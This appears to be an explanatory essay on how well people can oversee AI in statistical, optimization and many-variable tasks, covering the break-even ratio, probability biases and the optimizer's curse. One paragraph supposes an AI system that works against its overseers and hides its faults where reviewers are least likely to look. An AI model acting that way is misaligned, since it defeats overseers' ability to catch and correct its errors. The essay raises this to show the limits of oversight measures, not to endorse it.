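# Overseeing AI where human intuition is unreliable

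## What an overseer does, and when oversight helps

Human oversight of AI means people checking, correcting or limiting what AI systems do. Hospitals, banks, courts and AI companies rely on it, and many laws and guidelines require it. The usual rationale is that AI will sometimes be wrong and a sensible observer will notice. This works well enough when anyone can see the mistake, as when a photo caption calls a horse a sofa. It works much less well in statistics, optimization and problems with many variables, where AI adds much of its value and untrained human judgement is poor.

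An overseer is a person who approves, rejects, rates or audits what an AI system produces. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) defines overseers more narrowly, as people who reduce risks while a system is running, and distinguishes them from users. For example, a bank clerk may operate a credit-scoring system while someone else monitors it. The wider definition is more useful for most purposes, because a good deal of human influence over AI comes before a system runs or after it has finished.

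### Where a person can step in

In the most familiar arrangement, the overseer decides single cases, as when a radiologist confirms or rejects each reading or a loan officer signs off on each refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the strongest and slowest form of control, which turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. For example, an overseer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

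A person can also set the rule or objective without deciding individual cases. For example, a transport manager might tell routing software to minimise fuel use, late deliveries, or some mix of the two. That choice, including any mistake in it, then affects every delivery. Software that minimises average lateness may serve the same remote village last every day.

At companies that build AI models, raters say which of a model's answers they prefer, and developers use those preferences to train the model. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers cases where the model knows more about the task than its raters. Its example is code that raters cannot assess just by reading it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let weaker judges supervise more capable systems.

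Auditing happens last. An auditor checks a sample of finished work for faults, or compares a year of predictions with what happened. AISI points out that auditors find it hard to stay attentive when faults are rare.

These jobs call for different abilities, so a person may be bad at one and good at another. A doctor who cannot diagnose better than a machine can still say with authority that missing a case of meningitis is worse than ordering an unnecessary spinal tap.

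### Three kinds of problem

Statistical problems require estimating how likely something is from imperfect evidence. For example, a lender estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. Even the best possible lender will see some borrowers default, so a single default is weak evidence that the decision was bad.

Optimization means finding the best option among a great many. A courier with 15 stops can visit them in more than a trillion different orders. It is easy to check that a proposed route reaches every address, but almost nobody can tell by looking whether a shorter one exists.

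In other problems, the outcome depends on many variables, and the effect of one depends on the others. The selling price of a house, for example, depends on its floor area, street, age and roof, and on the season and interest rates. A new kitchen adds more to the price in one street than in another.

All of this is hard for an overseer because a wrong answer tends to look just like a right one. Ground truth, meaning the correct answer or actual outcome, would let someone score the judgement. But the lender waits years for it, and then gets it only for the applicants who received a loan. The courier may never get it. For some seventy years, researchers have compared experts with simple formulas in cases where the outcomes were known, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

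### Random and systematic error

When human judgement is unreliable, averaging the judgements of more people reduces random error, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. It does not remove systematic error, which pushes judgements in the same direction each time.

Suppose people guess the value of a $300,000 house, and their guesses scatter around the true value with a typical error (standard deviation) of $60,000. If the guesses are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, to $6,000 for 100 people and $600 for 10,000. If a high asking price has also shifted every guess upward by $30,000, the average lands near $330,000, give or take $6,000 for 100 people and $600 for 10,000. Adding people reduces the scatter of the average but not the $30,000 shift. If the shared shift is b and the scatter of individual guesses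 is σ, the average of n guesses has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, and only the second term shrinks as n grows.

The same is true of voting, but the effect is stronger. If 101 raters answer a yes/no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. On a misleading question, where each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

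AISI lists several sources of systematic error in ratings, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It also proposes experiments on remedies, such as pooling several raters' judgments and giving more weight to confident raters. Pooling can only reduce errors that differ from rater to rater. Similarly, a second signature on a decision adds little if both signatories would make the same mistake. Weighting by confidence could do more, but only if people are less confident when they are wrong, and on a misleading question they may well be more confident.

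### The break-even ratio

How good does an overseer have to be? For a yes/no task there is an exact answer. Let the AI be right with probability *a*. The overseer sees each answer and may overturn it. Call *c* the share of wrong answers that the overseer overturns, and *f* the share of right answers that the overseer overturns by mistake. Of the AI's right answers, a fraction 1 − *f* survives. Of its wrong answers, a fraction *c* becomes right, since overturning a wrong "yes" gives a correct "no". Accuracy after oversight is therefore

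*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Without oversight it was *a*. The difference is (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, and this is positive only if

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Oversight raises accuracy only if the overseer's chance of overturning a wrong answer, divided by their chance of overturning a right one, exceeds this ratio. This means more than half of the overseer's interventions must be correct.

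If an overseer catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct answers, the ratio of the two rates is 12, which would be very good.

| AI accuracy | Break-even ratio | Highest *f* that even an overseer who catches every error can afford | Accuracy after review by the overseer with *c* = 60%, *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 33% | 86.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% | 93.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% | 94.7% |

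The same person, with the same skill, adds eleven points to the weakest system and takes four points off the strongest, and organisations use the strong systems. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a workshop study, participants oversaw an automated exam grader and were told in their instructions that AI systems get used only if they are very good at their task, which makes their errors very hard for a person to detect.

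*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) provides a real example from lie detection. Participants judged whether statements were truthful or deceptive with a model's prediction shown to them. The better of the study's two models was right 90% of the time, which sets the break-even ratio at 9. Participants who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time. By the formula, even if they caught every one of the model's errors, they must have overturned about 27% of its correct answers to end up 14 points below it, so their ratio was below 4 at best. Giving participants information about the model's accuracy and confidence did not solve the problem.

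Getting better at rejecting bad advice may not improve overall accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. It compared giving people the AI's advice with having a person and the AI choose separately and a second person settle any disagreement. The people given advice were better than the tiebreakers at rejecting wrong answers, but they were less accurate overall. They also stuck with their first choice against correct advice, which was far more common than wrong advice.

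With weaker systems the bar is low and people clear it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with two AI answers to draw on. A randomly chosen AI was right a little over half the time, so the break-even ratio was not much above 1. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and the combined teams reached 81.7%. (Open questions do not fit the yes/no formula exactly. Where many answers are possible, an overseer who spots an error must also find the right replacement, which makes the task harder.)

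The ratio can differ between the cases a system handles, which is probably the most useful thing to know about it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had raters check facts, and looked at the items on which the AI's own confidence was 62% or lower. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the items the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Replacing the AI's verdicts with theirs would give a ratio of about 2.1. Raters who saw the relevant evidence, but not the AI's verdict, scored 79.3% and 64.0%, a ratio of about 3.1. Neither ratio is high enough to justify letting these raters overrule a system that is right 95% of the time. But if the AI's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy, the break-even ratio on these uncertain items is at most about 1.6, and both groups' ratios are above that.

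Some kinds of help widen the gap between *c* and *f* less clearly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

### What the ratio leaves out

This calculation treats all errors as equally costly, and often they are not. Suppose that wrongly stopping a genuine payment costs a bank $20 in staff time, and that letting a fraudulent one through costs $200. An overseer who reviews the payments that a 99%-accurate system has approved then needs a ratio of about 10, not 99. A drop in raw accuracy therefore does not by itself prove that an overseer did harm. Sometimes, though, the bank would do better to give the system those costs in the first place.

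Besides improving accuracy, involving a person can ensure that somebody bears responsibility for what a system does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons, that it should be possible to trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. An overseer might satisfy that condition without correcting any errors, but not by signing whatever appears on the screen.

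The formula's most serious omission is deliberate deception. It treats *c* as a fixed property of the overseer, which is reasonable if the system's errors are accidents. A system that worked against its overseers would place its faults where people are least likely to look, so a value of *c* estimated from ordinary errors would be far too optimistic. But catching such a system once could justify many false alarms.

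### How large the gap can be

A recent medical study measured how far an AI system can outperform the people who might check it. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published the study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The main test used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. They were general physicians, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

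*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes how the cases were simulated. Each case opens with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI can then ask questions and order tests before committing to one final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases only what a clinician could learn from each question or test. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong turn. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly problematic and judged that none gave the diagnosis away. A second model grades the final answer on a five-point scale, and an answer counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment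 as the true diagnosis.

So the 47-point gap comes from exceptionally difficult written cases, and from generalists working alone who would have called in a specialist in a real hospital. It doesn't measure patient outcomes. The gap was smaller on the study's more typical emergency cases, at 80% against 47%. It was smaller again in a separate *Science* study from April 2026 (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World ER Patients in a New Study*). That study used written hospital records of real emergency patients and a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was already an old model. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the AI was correct or close to it in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%.

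If the 83% and 36% are taken at face value, a physician who simply replaced the system's diagnosis with their own would lower accuracy on cases like these, because their ratio would be at most 1.3 and the break-even ratio is nearly 5. The figures are much weaker evidence about a physician who reads the system's diagnosis, looks at the tests behind it and asks whether it fits, since recognising a good answer can be easier than finding one. Microsoft's planned hospital study, with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, so it will not measure how well physicians can judge the system's diagnoses either.

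## How intuition misjudges probabilities and samples

People who oversee statistical output seldom have the right answer to compare it with, so they must judge how strongly signs such as an alarm, a bad month or a few errors in a small sample suggest a problem. Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people make such judgements using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. These shortcuts usually work, but when they fail, people tend to err in the same direction, so adding more overseers does little to correct the errors. Several of the worst errors persisted even when experimenters paid for correct answers.

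### Base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a population, before any evidence about a particular case. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 professionals. Some participants heard that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Everyone estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer. The two sets of participants gave almost the same estimates.

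The estimates for the two groups should have differed a lot. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the initial odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a sketch is twice as typical of engineers as of lawyers. In a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the odds that it describes an engineer rise from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of 82%. In a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, they rise from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%. For any sketch, the odds in the first group should be (7/3)², or about 5.44, times those in the second.

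Participants who got no sketch used the base rates correctly, putting the chance that a person was an engineer at 70% in one group and 30% in the other. But when participants read about "Dick", an able and well-liked man, both groups answered 50%. They ignored the base rates even though the sketch fit an engineer and a lawyer equally well. A fluent but uninformative comment on a case might lead an overseer to make the same mistake.

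Calling this "neglect" is slightly unfair, because later experiments suggest that averaging the answers obscures two strategies, one relying mainly on the base rate and the other on the description.

### What a flag means

Suppose one in 100 of an AI system's outputs is faulty. An alarm catches 90% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 9% of the sound ones. If the alarm flags an output, how likely is a fault? Many people would say about 90%. Counting 1,000 outputs gives a very different answer:

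| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 flagged outputs, 9 are faulty, so a flag means roughly a 9% chance of a fault. In Bayes' rule the same calculation is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

The alarm wrongly flags only a small share of the sound outputs, but there are 99 times as many sound outputs as faulty ones. People who answer 90% confuse the chance that a faulty output is flagged with the chance that a flagged output is faulty.

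Doctors also overestimate the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes an earlier finding about breast cancer screening, using an example in which 1% of the women have cancer and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive test therefore has a 7.8% chance of cancer. Of 100 physicians, 95 put it between 70% and 80%.

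The alarm is still useful. A flag raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 9%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. An overseer who inspects only the 98 flagged outputs can catch nine of the ten faults with a tenth of the work. Rejecting every flagged output without inspection would be a mistake, since it would discard 89 sound outputs to stop 9 faulty ones. If a second alarm had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first alarm's, an output that both flagged would have about a 50% chance of being faulty. Two alarms that use the same data probably won't be that independent.

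### Small samples

Tversky and Kahneman told undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Fifty-three students said the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller one. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the larger about 25.

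Small samples can mislead managers who compare error rates. Suppose an AI system errs in 10% of cases in every office that uses it, and each office checks 20 cases. About 12% of the offices will find no errors, while about 13% will find an error rate of 20% or more. A manager who ranks the offices may then try to explain differences that arose by chance.

People also give too much weight to a striking proportion. An urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first person has better evidence that red is the majority colour, because 80% is more than 60%. But each red ball doubles the odds that red is the majority and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The odds are 2³ = 8 to 1 for the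 first person and 2⁴ = 16 to 1 for the second.

### Regression to the mean

A trainee pilot's unusually good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one tends to be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructor does. This effect, called regression to the mean, misled experienced flight instructors. They noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one, and concluded that criticism works and praise does harm.

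The size of regression to the mean depends on how well one result predicts the next. If two measurements have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, a case that is *k* units from the average on the first will be about *rk* units from it on the second. Suppose an office's AI error rate was 4 percentage points above average last month, and the correlation between months is 0.5. Next month it should be only about 2 points above average, even if nobody does anything. A manager who retrained the staff in between would probably credit the training. Retraining a random selection of the worst offices and comparing them with the rest of that group would show whether it had worked.

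People also ignore regression to the mean when they make forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which participants read about a student teacher's performance in a single practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were as extreme as the ratings, although one lesson is weak evidence of how well someone will teach years later. The best of 20 AI models on one test will probably do less well on the next, because it was probably lucky as well as good.

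### Compound events

People overestimate the chance that everything will go right and underestimate the chance that at least one thing will go wrong. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, participants could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%, against 50% for the single draw. Participants also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, even though that bet wins 52% of the time.

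Small chances of error add up over a long task, which matters for overseers who approve such tasks. An AI agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete 50 independent steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

A related mistake, the conjunction error, is to judge two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1983, people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggests she is a feminist activist. Many then rate it more likely that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even though it makes the story less probable, which is a reason to be wary of a very specific explanation for why an AI's answer must be right.

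### Overconfidence and exponential growth

Researchers have asked people to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, such as the value of a stock index. The true value should fall outside such a range 2% of the time, but in most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it did so about 30% of the time. Experts' ranges were also too narrow, and scoring rules that rewarded honest probabilities did not eliminate the problem.

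People's probability judgments depend on how they are asked. In one experiment, some participants named values that they thought had a 10% chance of lying beyond the truth, but 24% did. Other participants saw those values and judged the odds. They gave an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, so they were somewhat too cautious. Asking an overseer how likely a forecast is to be too high may therefore be safer than asking for a range.

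People also become more confident when pieces of evidence agree, even if the agreement means little. Five indicators derived from the same data will usually agree, but they predict less well than five equally good independent ones.

People are also bad at estimating the results of repeated multiplication. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median answer was 512. Students who saw the numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The experiment is only indirect evidence about how people read growth curves, because the students had little time and this product grows even faster than an exponential. But the same mistake could hurt an overseer. If a software fault has corrupted 100 records and the number doubles every week, someone who sees 100 become 200 and expects another 100 each week will forecast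 1,100 after ten weeks. The actual number will be 102,400, and half of those records will have been corrupted in the last week.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the misjudged bets, the narrow ranges and the low products to anchoring, or starting from a figure at hand and adjusting it too little. Even an irrelevant figure can have this effect. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

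### How well the findings have held up

The main findings in this area have replicated fairly well, unlike many famous results in psychology. In a preregistered experiment with 623 people, eight of nine results from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper on judging probability by resemblance replicated. A separate replication confirmed the conjunction error for Linda and found no support for the idea that participants had misunderstood the word "and". The error did not appear for another character, James, so it seems to depend on the story. These replications are good evidence that people still give the same answers to the same written questions, but weaker evidence about professionals who have handled thousands of similar cases.

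### When intuition can be trusted

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied impressive ones. In their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to settle their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust if the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities.

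Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. After more than a decade of experience, they could recognise a type of fire, think of one plausible plan and imagine carrying it out to see if it would work, usually without needing to compare it with others. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. They couldn't at first explain how, but interviewers later identified the signs they were using, some of which were new to the medical literature.

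As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He found his assessments convincing, but results from the training school showed that they had almost no predictive value. Even after learning this, he felt confident in each new assessment. An overseer's feeling of certainty is therefore not a good guide to whether they are right.

Statistical training does not guarantee good intuitions. The participants in Tversky and Kahneman's first joint study included two statistics textbook authors. When these experts chose sample sizes by intuition, they made mistakes that the rules they knew would have prevented.

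Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, call a learning environment kind when the information people learn from closely matches the situations in which they use it, and wicked when it does not. Lending is wicked because lenders must judge all applicants but see outcomes only for some. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, add that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

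### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that researchers had been giving people the numbers in the wrong form. They imagined a doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people. Ten had a certain disease, and 8 of those had a symptom. Of the other 990, 95 had the symptom. The doctor needs only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance that a new patient with the symptom has the disease, which is 8 / (8 + 95), or 7.8%. The answer is the same as in the mammography problem, but the doctor doesn't have to multiply any percentages because the counts already include the base rate. Researchers call such counts natural frequencies, and "9 of 98" in the alarm example is one.

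To test the idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems, each in two of four versions. The versions used either probabilities or natural frequencies, and gave either the full set of figures or only the two needed for the final division. An answer counted only if it was exactly right and the student's written working showed valid reasoning. With probabilities, students solved 16% of the problems when given the full set and 28% when given only the two figures. With natural frequencies, they solved 46% and 50%.

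The wrong answers followed patterns. Some students multiplied the base rate by the detection rate and stopped, which in the alarm example would give 0.9%. Others gave the detection rate, 90%. A third group subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, which would give 81%. An organisation could use these figures to identify the mistakes its overseers are making.

Counts also help experts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians given counts answered correctly 46% of the time, and that counts helped in all four diagnostic tasks.

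Later research found that natural frequencies help, but most people still get the answer wrong. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, set out to reconcile twenty years of experiments. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the finished meta-analysis, natural frequencies raised the success rate from 4% to 24%. The people who most need help may also benefit least. In a study of 342 college students, Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that the gains went mainly to students who were already good with numbers.

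### Learning from experience

A different objection is that the classic experiments gave people no chance to learn. In the 1960s, a review of more than 160 experiments had concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, think a change in methods was an important reason why opinion then changed so quickly.

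In a typical older experiment, participants saw 12 poker chips, one at a time, from one of two bags with different mixes of colours. After each chip, they revised their estimate of which bag the chips came from, and they learned the answer at the end. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but not far enough. Kahneman and Tversky replaced the chips with a written description and asked for a single answer. Lejarraga and Hertwig found that 56% of the older experiments gave participants feedback, while none of the 30 experiments in Kahneman and Tversky's early papers did. The median number of responses per participant fell from 77.5 to 3.

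This comparison can't prove that experience caused the difference, since the two groups of experiments also differed in other ways. Gambling experiments provide more direct evidence. In a meta-analysis that Lejarraga and Hertwig cite, people who read the odds chose the option with the higher expected value about 55% of the time. People who instead drew samples, and saw every possible outcome at least once, chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time.

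But people who learn from experience tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, which is an especially serious problem for overseers. People who read about a rare event tend to make the opposite mistake. One reason experience misleads is that a small sample may not contain the event. If 1% of outputs are faulty, an overseer who inspects 50 of them has a 60% chance of finding no faults, which would lead them to relax.

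### How far better presentation helps

Once somebody has measured an alarm's error rates, better presentation can largely solve the problem of interpreting it. The software can do the division and display "about 9 of every 98 flags are real faults". For that figure to be right, someone must check a sample of outputs against ground truth, including outputs that the alarm did not flag, and repeat the check when the system or its users change.

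The alarm also doesn't show which 9 of the 98 flagged outputs are faulty. The overseer has to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and the break-even ratio measures how well they must do this for review to help. The ratio is 99 for all 1,000 outputs, but about 10 for the flagged ones, because 89 of those are sound and 9 are faulty. The overseer described earlier, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct answers, has a ratio of 12. Reviewing everything, they would fix 6 outputs and spoil about 50. Reviewing only the flagged outputs, they would fix about 5.4 and spoil about 4.5. The alarm therefore makes this overseer slightly useful instead of harmful, but only if they still catch 60% of the faults and spare 95% of the sound outputs when every case they see carries a warning.

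## How intuition fails with optimization and many variables

An overseer who suspects a fault usually checks whether the answer makes sense. For a price forecast, a stock order or a delivery plan, that means judging how several variables interact, and people can hold only a few in mind at once. They also have firm ideas of what a good answer looks like, some of which are wrong.

### How many variables a person can combine

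If a new kitchen raises a house's price more on one street than on another, kitchen and street interact. If that difference is larger for old houses than for new ones, three variables interact. If this pattern is stronger in spring than in autumn, four variables interact, and the pattern is already hard to picture.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 academics and graduate students to complete written descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. All the participants were used to reading this kind of data. Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. To separate the effect of more variables from that of more bars, the researchers also compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used 8 bars in total. Accuracy and speed fell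 significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

This limit applies only to variables a person must consider together. A surveyor can value a garage and then a garden, and add the two. Experts learn to treat a familiar combination as a single thing, and anyone can use a spreadsheet. But 10 variables have 1,013 possible interactions (2ⁿ − n − 1 for n variables), and 20 have more than a million. Most will be negligible in real data. An overseer can't tell which ones by looking, but a model trained on enough cases can often estimate the ones that matter. An overseer who finds a prediction odd may be comparing it with a mental version of the problem with only three or four variables. The disagreement could mean that the model is wrong or that the overseer left something out.

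### Ordering too close to the average

People also make poor decisions when only one quantity is uncertain. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock once, before knowing how many customers will come. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, had business students order an imaginary product that sold for 12 francs. Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, and unsold units were worthless. Each unit cost 3 francs in half the rounds and 9 in the other half.

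To find the best order, consider what one more unit is worth. At a cost of 3 francs, a unit earns 9 francs if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't. The 150th unit sells about half the time, so it adds 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 3 = 3 francs on average and is worth ordering. The 225th sells only a quarter of the time and adds 0.25 × 9 − 0.75 × 3 = 0, so the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs, the same reasoning gives 75. In general, for a price *p* and a unit cost *c*, the best order is the quantity *q* at which

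P(demand ≤ *q*) = (*p* − *c*)/*p*.

On average, the students ordered 177 units of the cheap product, when the best order was 225, and 134 units of the expensive one, when the best order was 75. Both errors were towards the average demand of about 150. These errors cost about 5% of the expected profit on the cheap product and about 60% on the expensive one. Fear of losses can't explain the pattern, because cautious students would have ordered too little of both. Schweitzer and Cachon suggest that the students either anchored on average demand or wanted to avoid the regret of missing the actual demand by a wide margin.

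The students saw the actual demand and their profit after every round, but their average orders did not improve. Students who had studied the problem in a course the year before did little better, ordering 187 and 142. When students in the first experiment changed their order between rounds, they moved it towards the last round's demand more than twice as often as away from it, although one round's demand did not help predict the next.

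*Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 40 students at each of two universities. Both groups made the same mistake. The report also cites experiments in which professional purchasing managers made this mistake, and in which it persisted over 100 rounds. But the evidence on experience is mixed, since Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a later study in which experience greatly reduced the error.

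An overseer with this bias would push a good system's orders towards the average, and the results would seem to justify it. If the system correctly orders 75 units, the product sells out about three times in four, and customers complain. If it correctly orders 225, some stock goes unsold about three times in four. Because correct orders look like mistakes most of the time, it is worrying when managers override planning software.

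### Why the best option disappoints

When software picks the best of many options, it usually overestimates how good that option is. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Suppose a company simulates 100 warehouse layouts, each of which would really save $1 million a year. The simulation is right on average, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of $200,000. The company picks the layout with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance that one of them is below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*), and the chance that all 100 are below *x* is Φ(*x*)¹⁰⁰. This reaches one half only at *x* = 2.46, so the largest error is more likely than not to exceed 2.46 standard deviations. Its average is

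∫ *x* · 100 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹⁹ d*x* ≈ 2.51,

where φ is the normal density. The winning layout therefore appears to save about $1.5 million, and the company gets $1 million.

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of options. It is 0.85 standard deviations for three options, 1.54 for ten and about 4.9 for a million. A short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, shows that some exaggeration is to be expected even if the options differ and the errors aren't normal. Call the chosen option *i* and the truly best option *j*. Let *V* stand for an option's estimated value and *μ* for its true value. Since *i* has the highest estimate, *V*ᵢ ≥ *V*ⱼ, and since *j* is truly best, *μ*ⱼ ≥ *μ*ᵢ. It follows that

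*V*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ ≥ *V*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ.

Suppose we choose the option with the highest estimated value. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is actually best, and its true value is no higher than that option's. So its estimate exceeds its true value by at least the error in the best option's estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is on average at least as high as its true value.

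The winner's estimate is most inflated when the options are equally good. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) Errors that the options share also matter less. If the simulation assumes the wrong fuel price and this raises every estimate equally, all the estimates are wrong, but choosing the highest doesn't add to the error.

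Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, emphasises that the decision may still be good. The winning layout is as good as any other, so an overseer who finds $1.5 million implausible should distrust the figure and gains nothing by rejecting the layout. If the error is random noise in the simulation, simulating that layout again with fresh random numbers gives an unbiased estimate.

Another remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average before choosing. If the layouts' true savings vary with a standard deviation of τ and the estimates have an error of σ, the adjusted estimate should keep only τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its distance from the average. With τ = $100,000 and σ = $200,000, that is one fifth, so an apparent saving of $1.5 million becomes $1.1 million. This removes the bias if τ and σ are known accurately. The same adjustment corrects for regression to the mean when a manager picks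 out the best-performing office.

### Why three-dimensional intuition misleads

A case described by 100 variables is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and such spaces do not resemble the three-dimensional one people live in. For example, almost all of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is near its surface. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius raised to the power of the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the inner part of a ball, out to 95% of its radius, therefore holds 0.95³ of the volume, or 86%, and the outer shell holds 14%. In 100 dimensions, the inner part holds 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the shell holds 99.4%.

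Suppose a clinic takes 100 independent measurements of each patient and calls a result normal if it falls in the middle 95% of the population. Only 0.6% of patients will be normal on all 100, and the typical patient will have five abnormal results. Similarly, when cases have many variables, an overseer who overrules a model whenever something about the case is unusual will overrule it almost every time.

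Looking for a similar past case also works less well when there are many variables. The distance between two random points in a cube has a standard deviation of about 38% of its average. In a 100-dimensional cube, the figure is about 6%. With that many variables, the most similar past case is only slightly more similar than the others, and its outcome may not help much in predicting the new one. Real variables are usually correlated, so 100 of them may behave more like ten independent ones, which makes the problem less severe.

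### Patterns that experts cannot see

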